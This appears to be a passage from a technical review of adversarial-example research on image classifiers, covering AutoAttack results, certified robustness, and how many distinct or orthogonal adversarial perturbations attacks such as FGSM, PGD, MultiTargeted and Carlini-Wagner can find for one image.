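Croce and Hein took the opposite approach in the same year. They assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
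3. The fast adaptive boundary attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which searches at random with up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as a failure for the network if any of the four attacks succeeds. Auto-PGD's rule for halving its step size removes one common cause of failed attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where an unusually long step of 2ε worked best.

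The DLR loss, which divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, removes another cause. For logits of 7, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −4/6, or −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −400/600, so the loss is unchanged, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. Dividing by the gap between the two largest logits would not work, since the loss would then equal −1 for every correctly classified image. The targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with the target's, and the third-largest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-largest, so that the loss still varies when the target ranks third.

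Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, their figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one. They also tested nine versions of randomised defences, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of them.

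The table shows why they used four attacks instead of one. It lists the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks, from the groups of Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao, Chan and Pang, at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Fast adaptive boundary | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
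| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate, and Square Attack succeeded less often. On each of the other four networks, at least one attack did very badly. On Xiao's network, the fast adaptive boundary attack failed on every image, while Square Attack did better than every gradient attack. Researchers now treat similar results from the component attacks as a sign that a network does not mask its gradients. Pan, for instance, tested networks trained with the weight reset and found that the boundary attack and Square Attack did not fool them on any image that the two versions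 of Auto-PGD had missed.

Xiao's network uses a defence called k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy, while an adaptive attack, which Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence, left it with 0.16%. A good standard test can still considerably overstate the robustness of a defence like this.

RobustBench's maintainers agree that adaptive attacks are useful, but object that they take a lot of time and, by definition, can't be standardised. They argue that AutoAttack is usually accurate enough if the leaderboard covers only certain kinds of model. RobustBench therefore asks for models without randomness or an internal optimisation loop, among other conditions, because defences with these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It also publishes the results of adaptive attacks when they show lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

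Evaluations have continued to overstate robustness since 2020. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes several recent cases. Defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it lost their apparent robustness once attackers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. An attack designed for losses in which one term's gradient overwhelms the other's beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

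### Comparing attacks at equal cost

AttackBench gives every attack the same limit on computation so that they can be compared fairly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises its results on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Auto-PGD came close to the best known result but used more computation than PDPGD, another gradient attack, especially on ImageNet. VFGA, a fast attack that stops early, succeeded less often on more complex models.

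Some attack implementations crashed because they mishandled starting points or class labels. An attack may therefore fail because of a bug in the attacker's code.

### The best current results

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top model on RobustBench has the 73.71% robust accuracy given earlier. It ranks above the model that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but lower under a tailored attack. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest model on it was from 2024, so it leaves out later work.

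*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71.07%, and 95.76% on clean images. The network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and about 80% of its training images came from a diffusion model. Most of the gain came from using a larger transformer and training it for 10,000 epochs. A smaller one trained for 2,000 epochs reached only 71.31%. Wu and colleagues tested their final networks only with AutoAttack, so a tailored attack might lower the 74.97% figure.

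The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255. It uses the same added processing step as the CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, so this figure may also be too high. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce the computation required, they started with small images and one-step attacks, then trained briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

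### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that an image's adversarial set is empty, meaning no perturbation within the budget changes the classification. It covers every attack within that budget, including ones nobody has invented yet, and masked gradients can't affect it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

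Interval bounds are the simplest way to get such a proof. The method replaces each pixel value with the range the budget allows and works out, layer by layer, the range that each later value could take. If the correct logit's lower bound is above every other logit's upper bound, no adversarial example exists within the budget. In the earlier example with two pixels, the classifier was wrong when m = −2 + 0.4a + 0.2b − 0.05ab rose above 0. With a budget of 2 levels, the last three terms can't exceed 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so m is at most −0.6 and the image is safe. With a budget of 3 levels, the limits are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.45, so the upper bound on m is 0.25 and the proof fails. The image is still safe, because the three terms can't all reach their limits at once and the true maximum of m is −0.65. This overestimate grows over the layers of a deep network, so developers usually have to train a network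 specially to keep the ranges narrow.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 can certify L2 robustness, changes the classifier instead. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this safe radius is 0.58. The developer has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. At that confidence and the same σ, the radius is only about 0.95 even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 includes perturbations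 with an L2 length of up to 1.74. Certifying against all of them this way would require more noise, which makes images harder to classify.

The gap between certified and attacked accuracy can be small. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that leaves only 64 undecided. Each either has an adversarial example that the attacks missed or is robust but the method couldn't prove it. CIFAR-10 is harder, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with the accuracy under attack that adversarial training achieved at large budgets.

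A certificate applies only to the norm and budget in the proof, and it can be wrong if the software that checks it has bugs. Talluri reports that a 2025 benchmark called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

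## How many different examples does each attack return for one image?

One run of FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack returns at most one adversarial example. The number an attacker can collect for an image therefore depends on how many starting points, target classes and settings they try, and on which examples count as different. A successful attack proves that an image has at least one adversarial example within the budget, while a certificate can prove that an image has none.

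### What "different" can mean

Two adversarial examples for the same image can differ in at least four ways:

- They have different pixel values. By this count, changing one value by one level makes a new example.
- The classifier puts them in different wrong classes. A CIFAR-10 image can have at most nine examples by this count, and an ImageNet image at most 999.
- They sit on different local maxima, or separate peaks, of the loss.
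- Their perturbations are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of the two is zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it can have at most 3,072 mutually orthogonal perturbations.

Suppose one perturbation raises every pixel value by 8 levels, and another raises one value by 7 and the rest by 8. The two images have different pixel values, but they would almost certainly count as one example by the other three measures.

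In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues measured how evenly perturbations spread over an image by dividing their L1 norm by their L2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio would be 1 if a perturbation changed a single value and about 55 if it changed all 3,072 values equally. When they attacked an undefended network on 500 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the spread depended on the norm, loss and optimiser. With the same norm and loss, a general-purpose optimiser produced a wider range of patterns than Auto-PGD. Two attacks can therefore succeed on the same image with quite different kinds of perturbation.

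### Why one example implies many others

Because logits vary continuously, an image that a network clearly misclassifies has infinitely many adversarial neighbours if pixel values can be any real number. It can also have a huge number on the 256-level grid. Suppose a wrong class leads by 0.5 logits and, near this image, changing any one value by one level shifts the lead by at most 0.01. An attacker can then change any 49 values by one level each, and the wrong class still leads by at least 0.01. These changes can stay within the budget, because a value already at the edge of the budget can move back towards its clean level. There are about 10¹⁰⁸ ways to choose 49 values out of 3,072, so the image has at least that many adversarial neighbours.

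A CIFAR-10 image has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible neighbours within 8/255. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them fooled the classifier, there would be about 10²⁷⁸⁰ adversarial examples.

Liang and colleagues make a similar point about the fixed-budget problem. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every allowed image beyond the decision boundary maximises it, so there can be infinitely many solutions whenever the budget exceeds the distance to the boundary. The minimum-distance problem can also have several solutions, but their perturbations are all the same size.

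### A case small enough to count

Take an image of 100 mid-grey pixels, each with a value of 0.5, and a two-class linear classifier in which each weight is +1 or −1. The clean image scores 3.9, the classifier is wrong when the score is below 0, and the L∞ budget is 0.1. The allowed region has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each corner is an image in which every pixel has moved up or down by the full 0.1.

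Each pixel's move either lowers the score by 0.1 or raises it by 0.1. If k pixels lower it, the new score is

3.9 + 0.1 · (100 − k) − 0.1 · k = 13.9 − 0.2k.

This is negative when k is at least 70. There are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 70 or more pixels out of 100, so that many corners succeed, or about one in 25,000.

FGSM returns the one corner where the changes to all 100 pixels lower the score, which falls to −6.1. If PGD runs long enough to cross the allowed region, it reaches the same corner from every starting point because the gradient is the same everywhere, so restarting it produces no new examples.

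A perfect L2 minimum-distance attack would move every pixel by just over 0.039 in the direction FGSM chose. The perturbation's length would be about 0.39, and the same image would also solve the L∞ problem. A perfect L0 attack would change eight pixels by up to 0.5 each, enough to turn them black or white. It would need eight because changing seven can lower the score by only 3.5. About 186 billion sets of eight pixels would work equally well, and the attack would return one of them.

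### The yield of the fast gradient sign method

FGSM has no random component, so an attacker can get more examples only by changing the budget or the target class. On CIFAR-10, trying each whole-level budget from 1 to 8 with one untargeted attack and nine targeted attacks gives at most 80 candidates, some of which may fail.

The 80 candidates lie along only ten directions, because changing the budget just rescales the perturbation, except where pixels are clipped at black or white. If the classifier is confident and one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, the untargeted direction is nearly the same as the targeted direction for that class.

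Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, varied the budget and the target for individual MNIST digits. They moved an image of a 1 along its untargeted FGSM direction. With a budget of 0.05, the network still classified the image as a 1. It classified the image as a 7 at 0.1 and as an 8 at 0.2, so a single direction gave examples in two wrong classes. The attack failed on another image of a 1 even at 0.2.

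They also ran targeted FGSM on an image of a 1, using seven budgets from 0.1 to 0.4 and all nine wrong digits as targets. The attack reached four of the nine targets. It first reached 8 at a budget of 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and both 2 and 3 at 0.3. It failed to reach the other five at any budget, so those targets account for 35 failures in 63 attempts. A larger budget doesn't always help a targeted attack, because a long step can carry the image all the way through the target's region and out the other side.

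Untargeted FGSM also produces some wrong classes much more often than others. At a budget of 0.2, it made the network classify 52.4% of the test set's 1s as 8s but only 0.6% as 6s, and it made the network classify 69.1% of the 0s as 5s. An attacker who used only this attack would therefore see only some of the errors the network can make.

### The yield of projected gradient descent

PGD can return one example per restart. Most evaluations keep only the most damaging result or stop at the first success, so an attacker who wants several examples has to save the result of every restart.

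Extra restarts mostly add examples for images that the attack can already fool. Yamamura and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 64 defended networks, once and then with five restarts. The extra runs raised the share of images fooled by less than 1 percentage point on every network. Robust accuracy therefore barely changes, even if each run returns a new adversarial example for the images that were already vulnerable.

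Mądry and colleagues used far more restarts on individual images. They started PGD at 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran it until the loss levelled off, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely together, with no extreme outliers. The paper shows the losses as histograms and gives no figure for the spread.

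The end points were far apart. The L2 distance between two of them was usually close to the expected distance between two random points in the allowed region. For n values and an L∞ budget of ε, that distance is about ε√(2n/3), or 1.42 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The angle between two perturbations was close to 90°. Some perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the clean image, so they pointed away from the direction a one-step attack would take.

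The distances are weak evidence that PGD found separate maxima, because if every run had added the same vector to its starting point, the end points would be exactly as far apart as the random starting points were. The angles are better evidence, because if the shared vector had been as long as the random part, the typical angle would have been about 60° instead of 90°. The runs therefore can't have shared much of their movement.

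Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of end points. It was highest at the two ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, which suggests that the ends are separate peaks. But a curved path might connect them without a dip. The loss along the whole line was well above the loss at a random point, so the network may misclassify every image on it. Two peaks can therefore belong to one connected region of adversarial examples.

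They didn't count how many different maxima the runs reached. In principle, the number could be estimated from how often two runs reach the same maximum. If there were N equally likely maxima, two runs would reach the same one with probability 1/N, and 100,000 runs form about 5 billion pairs. If no two runs reached the same maximum, N would probably be at least 1.7 billion, at 95% confidence. An actual count would need a rule for deciding when two runs had reached the same maximum, since an attack with a fixed step size rarely stops exactly at one.

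### Giving each restart its own target

Random restarts can keep missing an example that is easy to reach from the right side. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and an attacker can change one pixel by a levels, where a runs from −8 to +8. The two wrong logits minus the correct one are

−1 + 0.1a for class B, and −1 − 0.2a for class C.

The classifier never predicts class B, because that class's gap reaches only −0.2 at a = 8. It does predict class C at a = −8, where the gap is 0.6. PGD on the logit margin increases the gap of whichever wrong class has the higher logit. It moves to a = 8 and fails if it starts above zero, and moves to a = −8 and succeeds if it starts below zero. Each restart has a 50% chance of success, so two restarts have a 75% chance of at least one success.

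The MultiTargeted attack, from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), avoids this problem by giving each restart its own target class. Each run raises the target class's logit relative to the correct class's and ignores the other logits. In the example, the run aimed at class C succeeds from any starting point.

Gowal and colleagues proved that if the network is linear throughout the allowed region, MultiTargeted finds the highest possible logit margin with one run per wrong class. The margin is the largest of several linear functions, one for each wrong class. Gradient ascent always finds the maximum of each function, and the highest of these maxima is the maximum of the margin. They also tested PGD with two random restarts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs that had an adversarial example,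 PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time, or 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. MultiTargeted always succeeds in this setting.

They then compared the two attacks on adversarially trained networks, giving each attack 1.8 million gradient computations per image on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy. In the last column, an image counts as a failure if PGD, MultiTargeted or a mixture of them fooled the network.

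| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted | Any of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's group, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

MultiTargeted fooled the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group on 46 more images out of 10,000 than PGD did. A single restart per target did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. PGD was slightly better on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to how close to linear the networks are around each image. Their measurements suggested that the CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear there, while the MNIST network was not and needed more starting points.

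For ImageNet, attacking all 999 wrong classes would take too long, so the experiments targeted only the highest-scoring ones. Two targets were enough to beat PGD with the same amount of computation on all three networks tested.

Near-linearity is hard to reconcile with the widely scattered maxima that Mądry and colleagues found. In an exactly linear network, PGD on the logit margin could reach at most nine end points for a CIFAR-10 image, one per wrong class, apart from differences in pixel values that don't affect the margin. These differences could explain part of the distance between end points, but not why the loss dips between them. Mądry and colleagues didn't report distances for each network, so the scatter may come mostly from the less linear ones.

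### Starting from different outputs

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, kept the usual loss and changed the starting points. Random noise moves an image to a different place but hardly changes the network's output, so most uniform starting points look much the same to the network. Their method, output-diversified initialisation, has three steps:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
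2. Take two gradient steps, usually as long as the budget, to raise the weighted sum of the logits.
3. Run the ordinary attack from there.

A new draw of weights sends the next restart towards a different combination of classes.

Across 100 CIFAR-10 images with ten starting points each, the mean distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with diversified starts and 0.38 with uniform noise. Two ordinary PGD steps from uniform noise raised it only to 0.43. When one image was attacked 100 times from each kind of start, the runs with diversified starts ended with a wider range of losses.

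The next table compares the two kinds of starting point on adversarially trained networks. PGD had 20 restarts and took the same total number of steps with both kinds. The Carlini-Wagner attack had 10 restarts, and its ordinary starting point was random noise. Its figures are the mean L2 distance between each image and the closest adversarial example found for it.

| Dataset | PGD, uniform: accuracy | PGD, diversified: accuracy | Carlini-Wagner, random noise: distance | Carlini-Wagner, diversified: distance |
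|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the new starting points exposed about 160 additional vulnerable images out of 10,000. With tuned settings, the attack reduced accuracy to 44.00% using 3,000 gradient computations per image. Gowal and colleagues needed at least 180,000 to get within 0.1 percentage points of that figure.

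Tashiro and colleagues also tested six other CIFAR-10 defences. Going from one uniform start to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the 20 uniform starts with diversified ones lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points, with the largest drop from 56.49% to 39.52%. The advantage came from using several diversified starts. A single one was sometimes worse than a single uniform start, because a random combination of classes can lead the attack to a poor local maximum.

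These results measure how many images an attack succeeds on, not how many distinct examples it finds for each one. But they show that 20 restarts that differ only in their starting pixels can amount to far fewer than 20 separate attempts.

### Changing direction within one run

An attack can also explore several wrong classes without restarting. Yamamura and colleagues recorded which wrong class had the highest logit at each step of a CIFAR-10 attack. Auto-PGD switched to another class at least once on 1.36% of images, while their conjugate-gradient attack, ACG, did so on 42.47%. ACG averaged 2.14 switches per image and Auto-PGD averaged 0.02.

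The switches helped on images where Auto-PGD failed. ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed on only 0.68% of all images, but on 96.14% of those, the two attacks finished on different wrong classes. When both succeeded, they finished on different classes just 6.18% of the time, so running both would rarely give an attacker examples in two wrong classes.

Yamamura and colleagues also measured how widely each attack searched, using the last ten images it had visited. They linked any two images within a chosen distance of each other and calculated how strongly the links formed clusters. Their Diversity Index is 1 minus this clustering, averaged over all distances up to the width of the allowed region. It is higher when the attack spreads out than when it keeps returning to a few places. ACG scored higher than Auto-PGD on the three networks for which they plotted the index. Each attack still returned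 only one image per run, however many adversarial examples it had passed through during it.

### The yield of the Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack can return one example for each combination of target class, norm, confidence κ and starting point. Carlini and Wagner took one MNIST image of each digit and altered it so that the classifier would label it as each of the other nine digits. The L2 attack produced nine examples per image, and the L0 attack produced another nine. Carlini and Wagner judged almost all of the L2 examples visually indistinguishable from the originals.

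An attacker with a fixed budget couldn't use all nine, because some targets need much larger changes than others. In their comparison of loss functions on MNIST, using the gap between logits as the loss gave a mean L2 distance of 1.94 for the easiest target and 6.03 for the hardest. With an L2 budget of 2, an attacker could often reach the easiest wrong class but seldom all nine.

Varying the confidence setting, κ, multiplies the number of examples further. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), which tests ways of detecting adversarial examples, uses κ values of 0, 6, 14 and 22. With those four values, nine targets and three norms, the attack would return up to 108 examples for a CIFAR-10 image from one starting point, or 1,080 from ten. Many of these could be similar, because raising κ requires a larger lead for the same class. The four results for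 one target may therefore differ mainly in the size of the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner get additional starting points by drawing random images from a ball around the clean image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. They want only the smallest perturbation, but an attacker who wanted variety would also save the other adversarial examples, including those from different values of c. In the earlier example of the search for c, five of the seven trials succeeded.

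Rounding can reduce the number of distinct results. Two runs that approach the same minimum may end with pixel values a fraction of a level apart and round to the same image file. Distinct outputs should therefore be counted after rounding and after any repair needed to make the rounded image adversarial again.

### Comparing the three attacks

The table gives the largest number of examples each attack could return for one CIFAR-10 image with the settings shown. The Carlini-Wagner row is for the full search of 20 rounds with 10,000 steps each.

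| Attack | Settings | Most examples | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Eight budgets, untargeted and nine targets | 80 | 10 |
| PGD | 20 steps, 20 restarts | 20 | 400 |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 steps, 20 restarts for each of nine targets | 180 | 180,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Nine targets, four values of κ, one start | 36 | 7.2 million |

FGSM saves computation by reusing each gradient for all eight budgets, but its 80 candidates share only ten directions, and many may fail on a defended network. PGD's 20 results can lie far apart, and MultiTargeted can spread its results over several wrong classes. The Carlini-Wagner examples may exceed a given budget, so an attacker would have to discard those that do.

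No published study appears to run all three attacks on the same images and count their distinct outputs. Measuring robust accuracy doesn't require such a count. Even studies that use many settings tend to produce one example per image for each setting. For instance, *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* generates its adversarial examples once and reuses them in every experiment, so that randomness in the attacks can't affect the results.

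## In how many independent directions can one image be attacked?

A count of adversarial images is not very informative if most of them are near-copies of one another. Counting orthogonal perturbations avoids this problem. Two perturbations of length ε with a 10° angle between them are only 0.17ε apart, so one is a small variation of the other. If they are orthogonal, they are √2 · ε apart, which is more than the length of either perturbation.

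*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding many orthogonal perturbations from a single gradient. The method, called the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace, is based on a short geometric lemma.

### How many directions can share one gradient

The alignment of a perturbation with the gradient g is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. By the lemma, at most 1/α² mutually orthogonal unit vectors can each have an alignment of at least α with g.

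To prove it, take k such vectors, u₁ to uₖ. The dot product g · uᵢ is the component of g along uᵢ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these components can't add up to more than the squared length of g:

‖g‖² ≥ (g · u₁)² + … + (g · uₖ)² ≥ k · α² · ‖g‖².

Dividing by α²‖g‖² gives k ≤ 1/α².

An attacker can always reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, if the image has at least that many values. Among k coordinate axes, there is a diagonal that makes the same angle with every axis, and the cosine of that angle is 1/√k. Rotating the axes and the diagonal together until the diagonal points along g keeps the axes orthogonal to one another and gives each an alignment of 1/√k with g. For k = 3, the axes lie along three edges that meet at a corner of a cube, and the cube's main diagonal from that corner makes an angle of about 55° with each edge.

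Suppose the classifier makes an error once the loss has risen by γ. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of length ε in the direction u raises the loss by ε(g · u). This is at least γ if the alignment of u with g is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

(Tramèr and colleagues print this fraction upside down, but the lemma needs it this way round.) The largest number of orthogonal perturbations that should succeed is therefore

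k = ⌊1/α²⌋ = ⌊ε²‖g‖² / γ²⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 5, a gradient of length 2 and a necessary rise of 1.5, α is 0.15 and 1/α² is 44.4, so k is 44. Each of the 44 perturbations makes an angle of about 81° with the gradient.

Under the same approximation, the smallest successful perturbation points along the gradient. Its length is the distance to the decision boundary, D = γ/‖g‖, which is 0.75 in the example. The formula for the count then simplifies to (ε/D)², rounded down. The count depends only on the ratio of the budget to this distance, so a defence that doubled the distance would cut the count to about a quarter.

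A count of 44 doesn't mean the network has 44 separate weaknesses. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) point out in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that in a two-class linear classifier, the gradients at all inputs lie along one line. The lemma can still give 44 orthogonal perturbations for this classifier. Each has a component of length 0.75 along that line, and only that component affects the score.

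### Counts on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues first tested the method on a fully connected MNIST network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They used an L2 budget of 5. They didn't know in advance how much the loss had to rise, so they tried several values of γ and kept the one that produced the most misclassified images. They counted only perturbations that fooled the network, and also checked how many fooled a second, deeper network. They then repeated the experiment with two convolutional networks.

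The table gives averages per image, including results for two other search methods.

| Network attacked | Search method | Directions that fooled it | Directions that also fooled a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected | Second-order | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Linear region | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 15.18 | 2.24 |

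The gradient-aligned method found over 200 directions for the most vulnerable images on the fully connected network. The formula gives that many only if the boundary is about 0.35 away. In another experiment on fully connected MNIST networks, the mean distance to the boundary along the gradient was 1.64, which would give an image nine directions. A few images close to the boundary can therefore greatly raise the average number of directions.

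The second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. It finds the best perturbation, then the best one orthogonal to it, and so on. Because the curvature was slight, the first perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient. Any perturbation orthogonal to it therefore had almost no component along the gradient, and the second one failed. The gradient-aligned method succeeds because it divides the gradient equally among its directions.

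The linear-region method searches only the area around the image where the network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of images, and as many as 47 directions for a single image. But for 70% of images, none of its perturbations fooled the second network.

Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the directions they had found. These fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time. The rates on the second networks were 89% and 63%. If the loss is close to linear, reversing a successful perturbation lowers the loss, so perturbations drawn evenly from the whole space should fail at least half the time. The samples were therefore probably mixtures of those directions with positive weights. Any such mixture, rescaled to the full budget, is at least as well aligned with the gradient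 as a single direction, which would explain the high success rates.

The budget of 5 is large for MNIST. It allows a root-mean-square change of about 46 levels per pixel and is nearly three times the mean distance that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target class. Because the count grows with the square of the budget, a budget of 2 would reduce the average from 44 to about 7.

### Keeping the directions orthogonal

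Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in the MNIST counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which changes the angles between perturbations. Suppose two pixels are black, with a value of 0. The perturbations (+0.3, +0.3) and (+0.3, −0.3) are orthogonal, but a pixel can't go below 0, so clipping turns the second into (+0.3, 0), which is only 45° from the first. When Paiton and colleagues recreated the vectors for 100 MNIST images, no pair was exactly orthogonal after clipping. The counts of 44 and 15 therefore apply to perturbations that were orthogonal only before clipping.

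Their own method builds the pixel limits into the search. It looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network and gives a valid image, then for the smallest such perturbation orthogonal to the first, and so on. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a binary search sets the balance between the perturbation's length and the loss.

Without pixel limits, this procedure would find at most nine directions for a ten-class linear classifier, because only nine independent directions can change the gaps between the logits. Finding many more than nine is evidence that the boundary curves around the image. The gradient-aligned method can't provide this evidence, because it can return dozens of directions even for a linear classifier.

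Paiton and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one undefended and one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.5. They used 100 images that both networks classified correctly. The search found 50 directions for every image, the most they looked for, so the full number may be larger. However, they did not limit the length of the perturbations, and later directions needed longer ones.

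They also reported each network's accuracy under perturbations of limited length in each of the first ten directions. Dividing these figures by the accuracy on clean images gives the number of images, out of 100, with a successful perturbation within the budget:

| L2 budget | Undefended, first direction | Undefended, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
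|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

At an L2 budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, every image could be attacked in at least ten independent directions on the undefended network. On the adversarially trained network, 28 images had at least one such direction, but only seven had more than one. So adversarial training reduced the number of directions even for most of the images it failed to protect. For eight of the ten original classes, the remaining directions led to a more even mix of wrong classes.

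Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of the directions to see what lies between them. The distance grew smoothly as they added directions, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie in thin spikes. They could measure this distance only where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, which was true of at least 40% of the mixtures for the undefended network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

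On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 images, even without a budget. Paiton and colleagues attribute this to the digits' nearly black and nearly white pixels, which leave little room for changes. The result is hard to reconcile with the older average of 44 directions within a budget of 5. Clipping may have inflated the older count, but the newer search's optimiser also worked poorly on MNIST and may have missed some directions.

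### Directions under an L∞ budget

The lemma applies to L2 budgets. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) extended it to L∞, where the best single step is the FGSM step. A simple way to get k orthogonal perturbations is to divide the pixel values into k equal groups and apply the FGSM step to one group at a time. On average, each perturbation produces 1/k of the rise in loss predicted for an FGSM step on the whole image.

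A better construction changes every value in every perturbation. For k = 4, it uses these patterns of signs:

- (+, +, +, −)
- (+, +, −, +)
- (+, −, +, +)
- (−, +, +, +)

Any two of them agree in two places and disagree in two, so they are orthogonal. The attacker repeats a pattern across the image and flips the FGSM step wherever the pattern has a minus. Each perturbation then follows FGSM for three-quarters of the values and opposes it for the rest, which gives half the predicted rise on average. (The attacker assigns values to places in the pattern at random, so that the largest gradient entries don't all fall on the minus signs.)

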